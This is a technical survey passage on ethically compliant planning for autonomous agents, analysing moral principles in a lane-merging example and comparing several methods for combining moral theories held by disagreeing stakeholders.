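Act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule both rely on a correspondence function, which estimates where the other cars are, and an impact function, which estimates how the agent's move shifts them. To test how much these functions matter, Nashed and colleagues replaced each with a version that treats all possibilities as equally likely.

With an uninformative impact function, the car always continued under both principles, even at zero tolerance. Such a function makes every shift equally likely whatever the agent does, so the other cars have the same predicted future under ALLOW as under CONTINUE. Both actions therefore tie for the highest total, and act utilitarianism permits both. The Golden Rule must also treat them alike, and here it permitted both. The car then picks the faster one, CONTINUE.

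With an uninformative correspondence function and a normal impact function, act utilitarianism gave a mixed policy up to a tolerance of 23.43, and the Golden Rule had no solution below a tolerance of 60. At −1 per step, a loss of 60 equals a minute's wait if each step lasts a second. The merge has only four cars, and no threshold exceeds 4 when both functions are intact. The threshold of 60 must come from placing cars in situations they could not be in.

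The authors conclude that the structure of both functions affects performance. The first result is more worrying because nothing in the output reveals the fault. A solution exists at every tolerance and the solver certifies that it satisfies the moral principle, yet the car behaves exactly as if it had no moral principle. The price of morality, the largest loss of task value that the principle causes, is zero, which might look like a good result. Checking whether a system is realizable can detect requirements that are too strict for the road, but not a model that contains no information.

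### Price and tolerance

Nashed and colleagues found that raising the tolerance does not always lower the price of morality, even when the policy changes. This is because the price is the agent's largest loss in any state. Suppose a principle reduces the agent's performance by 3 in one state and by 1 in another. If a higher tolerance permits a better action only in the second state, the agent's performance improves, but its largest loss is still 3. This happened with act utilitarianism, where several different policies had the same price. Averaging over states would have shown the improvement.

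Under act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule, raising the tolerance never increases the value lost by complying, because a higher tolerance only adds permitted actions. The loss reaches zero once the tolerance is high enough to permit everything. Before that point, the two principles lead to different policies, and the only one they share is to always continue. Some policies are unavailable under a given principle at any tolerance. "Ethically Compliant Planning Within Moral Communities" acknowledges that it remains difficult to predict which policy a principle will produce, and suggests making such systems easier to interpret.

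### The cost of building the constraints

Building the constraints often takes longer than solving the constrained problem. Suppose the agent has $n$ states and $|A|$ actions, and each of $k$ community members has $m$ states. The leading term in the paper's upper bound for the Golden Rule is $3|A|kn^2m^2$ computations. For act utilitarianism it is $|A|$ times larger, because the bound assumes that the program recalculates every action's total each time it checks one action. If $n$ and $m$ both double, both terms increase sixteenfold.

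The veil takes only about $knm(v+2)$ computations, where $v$ is the number of hidden factors, because it doesn't require predicting how a move will affect anyone. With seven positions per lane, the bound is nearly $10^{15}$ computations for the Golden Rule and about $10^8$ for the veil with one hidden factor.

In practice, planning took far less computation than the bound allows. Most moves can shift another car to only a few places, so most of the probabilities are zero and the program can skip them. With about 100 states per car and four modelled cars, the program generated policies in under a second.

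Computing time grows in proportion to the number of members, much more slowly than if the system planned for everyone jointly. Fourteen cars with 1,700 states each have over $10^{45}$ combinations of states, including impossible ones. The single-move estimate of harm described above avoids planning over all these combinations. Developers could save more time by modelling fewer members or using coarser models, but Nashed and colleagues warn that this may make the system perform worse.

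### Why the veil's program cannot give anything up

An agent can sometimes satisfy the veil by accepting a lower value for itself, as in the open lane above. The paper's linear program cannot represent that choice. *Ethically Compliant Planning Within Moral Communities* doesn't discuss this problem, but the problem follows from the form of the program.

Occupancy measures don't directly give the value of each separate state, so Nashed and colleagues use the other standard linear program for an MDP, the *primal* form. Its unknowns are the values $V_s$ themselves:

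$$\min_V\ \sum_s d(s)V_s$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad V_s\ge\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_{s'}]\quad\text{for every } s,a.$$

The solver makes the state values as small as possible while keeping each one at least as large as what any action in that state would yield. If there are no other constraints and every state has a positive chance of being the starting state, these are the optimal values $V^*$. The veil adds the constraint $|V_s-V_i(s_i)|\le\tau$ for every matching pair of states.

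Because the first constraint covers every action, including the best one, no permitted $V_s$ can be below the optimum. Petrik and Zilberstein (2010), in *Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation*, state this as a lemma. *Approximate Dynamic Programming via a Smoothed Linear Program* (2009) gives a short proof in terms of costs, which works for rewards with the inequalities reversed. If we start with any values that satisfy the constraint and repeatedly replace each with what the best action would yield given the current values, no value ever goes up. The values converge to $V^*$, so they can't have started below it.

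No policy can do better than the optimum in any state, so the values of actual policies are all at or below $V^*$. The program searches values at or above $V^*$, so the two sets share only $V^*$.

Suppose an agent has a single state that it never leaves and a discount factor of 0.5. It can go fast for a reward of 0 per step, or slowly for −1. Always going fast has a value of 0, and always going slowly has a value of $-1/(1-0.5)=-2$. Another car in a matching state has a value of −2, and the tolerance is 0.5. Always going slowly therefore passes the veil's test with a difference of zero. But the program requires $V\ge 0+0.5V$ for the fast action, which means $V\ge 0$, while the veil requires $V$ to be between −2.5 and −1.5. No value meets both requirements, so the solver finds no solution, even though always going slowly is one.

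The solver can also make the opposite error. If the other car's value is 1, perhaps because it collects some reward that the agent can't, neither policy passes the test, because the fast policy differs by 1 and the slow one by 3. But the program accepts $V=0.5$, which satisfies both of its constraints, and the best action given that value is to go fast. The solver therefore returns a policy that fails the test and a value that no policy can achieve. This error is worse than the first because the method is meant to guarantee compliance.

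A simple repair is unlikely. Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the values policies can reach may form a non-convex set, where a straight line between two reachable points can pass through unreachable ones. The permitted values in a linear program always form a convex set, so no single linear program can describe a non-convex set of reachable values exactly. A designer could make both the policy and its values unknowns, but the program would then have to multiply unknowns together. Petrik and Zilberstein use programs with such products for a related problem and note that solving them optimally is NP-hard, so the solving time may grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and the veil could lose its speed advantage.

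The reported results neither reveal the flaw nor depend on it, because a correct program would have produced the same pattern. In the lane-merging example, Nashed and colleagues give the other cars the agent's own state space and the values of the unconstrained policy, which ignores morality. When one of two matching states is better than the other, an agent in the worse state can't do better than the optimal value there. It can get close enough to the other car's value in the better state only if the tolerance is at least the difference between the two optimal values. Once the tolerance covers the largest such difference, the unconstrained policy passes the test in every state. The test itself therefore leads either to no solution or to CONTINUE.

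If the experiments used those values, the threshold of 1.69 is the most that being in the better lane can be worth, and the threshold of 1.50 is the most that moving can be worth compared with standing still. The threshold for hiding both factors is 1.78. It could not be lower than 1.69, because hiding both keeps all the old comparisons and adds new ones. Exposing the flaw would require a community whose values differ from the agent's, such as slower lorries.

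According to the caption of the paper's table of tolerance ranges, stochastic policies, which choose actions at random, are still possible under the veil, although the results show only deterministic ones. Below the thresholds, randomness doesn't help, because a random policy can't do better than the optimum either. Above them, a policy that sometimes gives way might pass the test, but the program settles on the optimal values, so nothing would lead it to choose that policy unless giving way leaves the agent no worse off.

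### What the models leave out

Nashed and colleagues argue that in ethical systems, decisions made while designing the model may matter even more than the algorithm. Mathematicians understand the errors of approximate algorithms, relative to an agreed objective. But a modeller who drops a variable follows no standard, offers no formal guarantee and rarely tells users about the choice. The paper's example is a meal planner that finds the best answer for nutrition within its model but can still be of little use, because it ignores allergies, religious restrictions, cost and whether the user also has children to feed.

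In the merge simulation without accident risk, the Golden Rule has a solution at every tolerance, so that version alone gives no reason to suspect a problem. Adding accident risk removes every solution below a tolerance of 0.50.

*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* describes a power plant that sets electricity prices and decides which neighbourhoods to cut off when demand exceeds supply. If its model contains only a high and a low price, customers may pay the high price when a normal one would have been best. If the model divides the area into fewer neighbourhoods, the plant can only cut off larger blocks, so some people may lose power unnecessarily. A moral constraint can't fix either problem, because it only removes options and the better option was never in the model.

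"Ethically Compliant Planning Within Moral Communities" proposes cataloguing the variables that designers tend to leave out. Researchers could check whether these often concern social groups, feedback effects or things that are hard to measure, or whether designers drop them because they would make the state space too large. For small problems, developers could start with the fullest model they can build and then solve reduced versions of it, so that others can see and criticise each simplification. This is impractical for most real problems, so for those the paper recommends that developers state their assumptions in writing. It treats approximate moral theories and unstated moral communities as acceptable if developers clearly communicate the shortcomings. This seems too lenient where the people at risk never agreed to use the system, since documenting that a model omits cyclists does little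 to protect them.

Nashed and colleagues' stronger recommendation is to consult the people affected before building the ethical context. AI developers are less socially and culturally diverse than the places where their systems operate, so they need local people to help identify who has a stake and what those people value. The researchers doubt that crowdsourcing can replace this consultation. They consider results from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, or the Moral Machine, an online experiment about crash dilemmas, too general for a particular application. They recommend meeting with stakeholders, perhaps with social scientists as mediators. For example, at a merge beside roadworks, a construction worker would probably soon notice that none of the five state factors records whether anyone is standing in the closed lane.

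## When stakeholders hold different moral theories

A moral community model specifies whose welfare counts, but not whose moral theory applies. If one driver is a utilitarian and the driver behind her believes in fixed duties, the model can't represent this difference. The designer picks one theory and applies it to everybody.

The people who have to approve a system may well disagree about which moral theory it should follow. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) repeats Bogosian's 2017 argument that, because people disagree so widely about ethics, a judgement based on any single theory is unlikely to be right.

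### Requiring every theory to agree

Svegliato and colleagues give the problem one sentence, in the ethics statement at the end of their AAAI paper. They suggest that designers could perhaps resolve conflicts between stakeholders by joining several moral principles with "and", so that a policy has to satisfy all of them. They don't develop or test the idea, but its consequences are easy to work out. If $\Pi_{\rho_k}$ is the set of policies that satisfy principle $\rho_k$, the joint system may use only the overlap:

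$$\Pi_{\text{joint}}=\Pi_{\rho_1}\cap\Pi_{\rho_2}\cap\dots\cap\Pi_{\rho_n}.$$

Each extra theory can remove policies from the set that all the theories permit but cannot add any, so the best task value the agent can reach either stays the same or falls. This set can be empty even when each theory permits some policies on its own.

This happens with the two cars at the merge. Act utilitarianism with a tolerance of 1 permits only ALLOW, while the Golden Rule with a tolerance of 0.5 permits only CONTINUE. The problem therefore has a solution under either theory alone, but not under both together.

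Raising the utilitarian tolerance from 1 to 2.6 restores a solution in which the car continues. Raising the Golden Rule's tolerance from 0.5 to 1 also restores a solution, but the car gives way. The sizes of the two changes can't be compared directly, because the utilitarian tolerance measures a shortfall in the total and the Golden Rule's measures a loss to a single car. The mathematics doesn't determine which theory to relax, so somebody has to choose, and that choice decides which of the two cars does badly. If designers raise both tolerances in an attempt to be fair, both actions are allowed, and the car chooses CONTINUE because it better suits its own task.

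The published merge results don't show how often two theories would clash like this, because they list only the policy the car chose under each principle, not every policy it could have chosen. A joint solution is guaranteed once the utilitarian tolerance reaches 3.80 and the Golden Rule tolerance reaches 0.48, because always continuing then satisfies both principles. However, the car then drives as it would with no moral principle.

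Combining two theories' constraints usually adds little computational difficulty, because a linear program with two sets of linear constraints is still a linear program. The veil of ignorance is harder to combine with other theories because its program uses state values instead of occupancy measures. A designer could delete the actions that the Golden Rule forbids and then run the veil's program on the remaining actions. This method won't work for a budget of neglected duties, because the budget depends on how often the car takes each action, which the veil's program doesn't represent.

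Joining principles also gives every theory a veto, however few people hold it. A stakeholder who wants to stop a project can do so by insisting on a low enough tolerance. The method therefore suits prohibitions that are easy to obey together, such as bans on speeding and on using the street beside the school.

### Ranking theories and counting objections

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) propose a different model, the *Multi-Moral Markov decision process*, in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. It keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP and runs for a fixed number of steps. A set of moral theories replaces the task reward, and each theory has its own way of scoring what happens. For example, utilitarianism might use a number, while a rule against stealing might just record whether the agent stole. Stakeholders rank the theories and can rank two equally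 if they are unsure or have no preference.

The planner chooses a policy with a procedure adapted from Sven-Ove Hansson's *hypothetical retrospection*, in which a person imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. For each policy and possible outcome, the planner creates an argument that the policy was right, given that outcome and its probability. An argument for policy A attacks an argument for policy B, under a given theory, if A's outcome was better than B's and A also had the better expected result beforehand. Because of the second condition, bad luck alone doesn't make a policy wrong. For example, a company could choose between making beauty products and researching a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it researches the drug and fails, the failure doesn't show that it chose wrongly. An attack doesn't count if a higher-ranked theory favours policy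 B.

The planner then calculates each policy's *non-acceptability*,

$$\mathcal N(\pi)=\sum_{h}P(h)\,n(h),$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of outcome $h$ and $n(h)$ is the number of theories that produce a successful attack on it. It returns the policy with the lowest total. There is always one, at least when the agent has no budget to keep to.

In the paper's example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla has some. If Hal waits for a delivery, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each of the next two hours, so he dies with probability 0.84. If he steals Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Suppose utilitarianism, with a utility of −10 for each death, has the same rank as an absolute rule against stealing. The expected utility is −8.4 for waiting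 and −5 for stealing, so utilitarianism produces attacks on waiting in every outcome where Hal dies, which gives waiting a non-acceptability of 0.84. The rule produces attacks on stealing in every outcome, which gives stealing a non-acceptability of 1.0, so Hal waits. If either theory outranked the other, the policy it favours would have a non-acceptability of 0.

The printed formula counts every attacking argument separately, which would give stealing a score of 3 because waiting has three possible histories and each one produces an attacking argument. This example instead counts each theory once per outcome, as the formula above does.

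Because the method uses only the direction of each comparison, nobody has to convert deaths and thefts into a common unit, but the method also ignores the size of the stakes. If a hundred other patients were sure to die whenever Hal died waiting, waiting would still score 0.84 and stealing 1.0, and Hal would still wait. In a tie, the method also counts theories rather than the people who hold them. If stakeholders added a second theory that agreed with utilitarianism here, waiting would score 1.68 and Hal would steal, so whoever draws up the list of theories has a good deal of power over the result.

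### The lost-insulin experiment

The experiment uses a longer version of the story. The delivery is 200 minutes away, each step takes 10 minutes, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step without insulin. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 0.2 chance of being arrested and forced to wait. While searching, he can leave a large sum of money, which has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost of the insulin, or a small sum, which has a 0.1 chance. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step without her insulin. One theory considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. Some runs add a rule against stealing, or a milder rule that permits stealing with compensation.

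| Theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, tied | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Both, tied with a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both, with the compensation rule instead | Steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 |

The 0.109 matches the probability that Hal steals the insulin and Carla then dies. Hal gets the insulin only if he survives two steps and avoids arrest, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128. Carla then faces 18 steps without insulin and dies with probability $1-0.9^{18}$, or about 0.85, and multiplying the two gives 0.109. Kolker and colleagues suggest that the figure probably reflects outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but their definitions rule this out. No other policy gives Hal better odds, so his own theory cannot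 produce an attack.

The other scores follow in the same way. The ban adds the 0.128 chance of a theft, for a total of 0.237. The compensation rule adds only the 30% of thefts that the money doesn't cover, or 0.038, for a total of 0.147. The paper's table ranks Carla's theory below the others in that last run, but the score fits a three-way tie, so the label is probably a mistake.

In the two-hour version, Hal waits when the ban ties with concern for welfare, but in the longer version he sets out to steal. The main reason is that he will probably die or be arrested before he can steal anything, so the ban contributes 0.128 instead of 1.0. This is odd, because a theft's chance of success seems a poor guide to whether it is justified.

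The planner took about 45 to 60 milliseconds per run on a laptop. It first discards any policy that is worse than another on one consideration and no better on the rest, which left eight policies to compare in these runs. The number of outcomes per policy can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Whether a planner should be able to refuse

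Kolker and colleagues criticise ethically compliant systems for using a single moral principle and for sometimes finding no moral policy, whereas their own planner finds the best one available. The first criticism is fair to the published systems, although combining principles would answer it in theory. The second reflects a real disagreement, because Svegliato and colleagues and Nashed and colleagues both treat the absence of a moral policy as a useful signal to reconsider the system.

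The answer depends on whether leaving the machine switched off is a real option. The makers of a merging car can keep it off the road until the stakeholders settle their differences. But waiting is one of Hal's two choices, so a planner that returned nothing would in effect choose it. Similarly, a rescue robot already inside a burning building can't avoid the choice by doing nothing.

A planner could perhaps do both, by returning the least bad policy and reporting its non-acceptability as a warning. But designers shouldn't rely on that warning, as one of the insulin runs shows. In that run, each step added 1 to the task cost until Hal had insulin, and the expected total could not exceed 18.5. The two theories, Carla's welfare and the ban on stealing, were ranked equally. The planner chose a policy that involved stealing, yet its non-acceptability was 0. Presumably every policy within the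 limit involved stealing, so none could attack another for it.

A score of 0 therefore means that no alternative within the budget was better, but the agent may still have broken a rule. If designers had given an ethically compliant system the same ban and budget as constraints, it would have returned no policy, and they would have learned that staying within the budget required theft. The budgeted planner is also guaranteed to return a policy only because the paper assumes that at least one fits the budget.

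### Weighting theories by credence

An earlier approach gives each theory a *credence*, or degree of belief. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simulated agents this way and suggested that credences could come from the designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders. The theories' scores would need a common scale to be added up and weighted by credence, so they used a voting system instead.

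In *Nash voting*, each theory has a fixed budget of votes to use over an episode. Ecoffet and Lehman tried it on the trolley problem, in which the agent can divert a runaway trolley away from several people and towards one. In a single decision, the theory with the higher credence determined the action no matter how many people were on the track. *Variance voting* rescales the theories' preferences to have equal variance before weighting them. Its result depended on the number of people, but adding an option that neither theory would choose could change it. In a single decision with five people on the track, utilitarianism needs just over half the credence for the agent to divert the trolley. If the agent also has a "doomsday" option that both theories rank last, utilitarianism needs about 89%, based on the paper's numbers.

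In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) question whether credences should be fixed. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a hospital under military blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of insulin in another, which could save many diabetics if the blockade lasts. The robot lacks the time and computing power to predict reliably whether the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil reduce the credence of utilitarianism for the insulin room only.

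They show that a broad class of methods can then choose an action that every theory ranks below the same alternative. Suppose the insulin room beats the patient's room 10 to 9 under utilitarianism and 2 to 1 under a duty-based theory, and the robot has equal credence in both theories. If the robot cuts the utilitarian weight for the insulin room to a tenth of its original value and rescales that room's weights to sum to 1, the room averages about 2.7. The patient's room averages 5, so the robot saves the patient.

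Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The result looks more like a sign that the uncertainty is in the wrong place. A bad forecast of the blockade is a reason to doubt the forecast rather than utilitarianism, and an MDP can already represent that doubt in its transition probabilities. Their best reply is that a small robot may be unable to work out those probabilities.

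### Leaving a task only when both theories agree

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) applies "and" to departures from a task instead of whole policies. Its simulated rescue vehicle has orders to save one victim but may meet others on the way. The "utilitarian-deontic" version diverts to another victim only if no rule forbids it and doing so raises total utility. Otherwise it continues its task, so it always has something to do.

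A "dutiful" version adds a third condition, that the assigned victim must still be reachable in time. Across 1,000 random scenarios in which hazards caused no delay, the first version completed 50.7% of its assigned rescues and saved 1.361 victims on average, while the dutiful version completed 81.1% and saved 1.540. The third condition helps because these agents consider one diversion at a time, and it blocks some short-sighted ones. An extra condition could never improve the task value of an ethically compliant system, because the solver already finds the best permitted policy.

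Muñoz-Avila and colleagues fixed the combination of theories in advance, so their agents don't represent stakeholders who disagree. Still, their design illustrates the effect of a default, since the agent obeys its orders when the two theories conflict over a diversion.

### The same merge under each method

These methods treat the disagreement in the two-car merge differently. Joining the two principles at their original tolerances gives no policy. In the Multi-Moral MDP, with the theories tied and one certain outcome per action, utilitarianism produces an attack on CONTINUE and the Golden Rule produces one on ALLOW. Both actions score 1, and the budgeted planner breaks the tie by task cost, so the car continues. Variance voting rescales any preference between two options to the same size, so the theory with the higher credence wins in a single decision. A rebel agent ordered to merge would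 treat ALLOW as a departure from its orders, fail the Golden Rule's test and continue.

| Method | Always returns a policy? | Does any theory keep a veto? | Who sets the numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining principles with "and" | No | Every theory | Designers set the tolerances |
| Multi-Moral MDP | Yes, if some policy fits the budget | In effect, a theory ranked alone at the top | Stakeholders rank the theories |
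| Voting by credence | Yes | None | Designers, or a survey of stakeholders |
| Utilitarian-deontic rebel agent | Yes, it continues its task | Both theories, over departures only | Designers |

The Multi-Moral MDP and the rebel agent settle this disagreement in favour of the car's task, which suits whoever assigned it. Of these methods, only joining the principles leaves the question for people to settle. None of the experiments took ranks, credences or tolerances from actual stakeholders, so there is no evidence yet on whether people who disagree about ethics could agree on those numbers.
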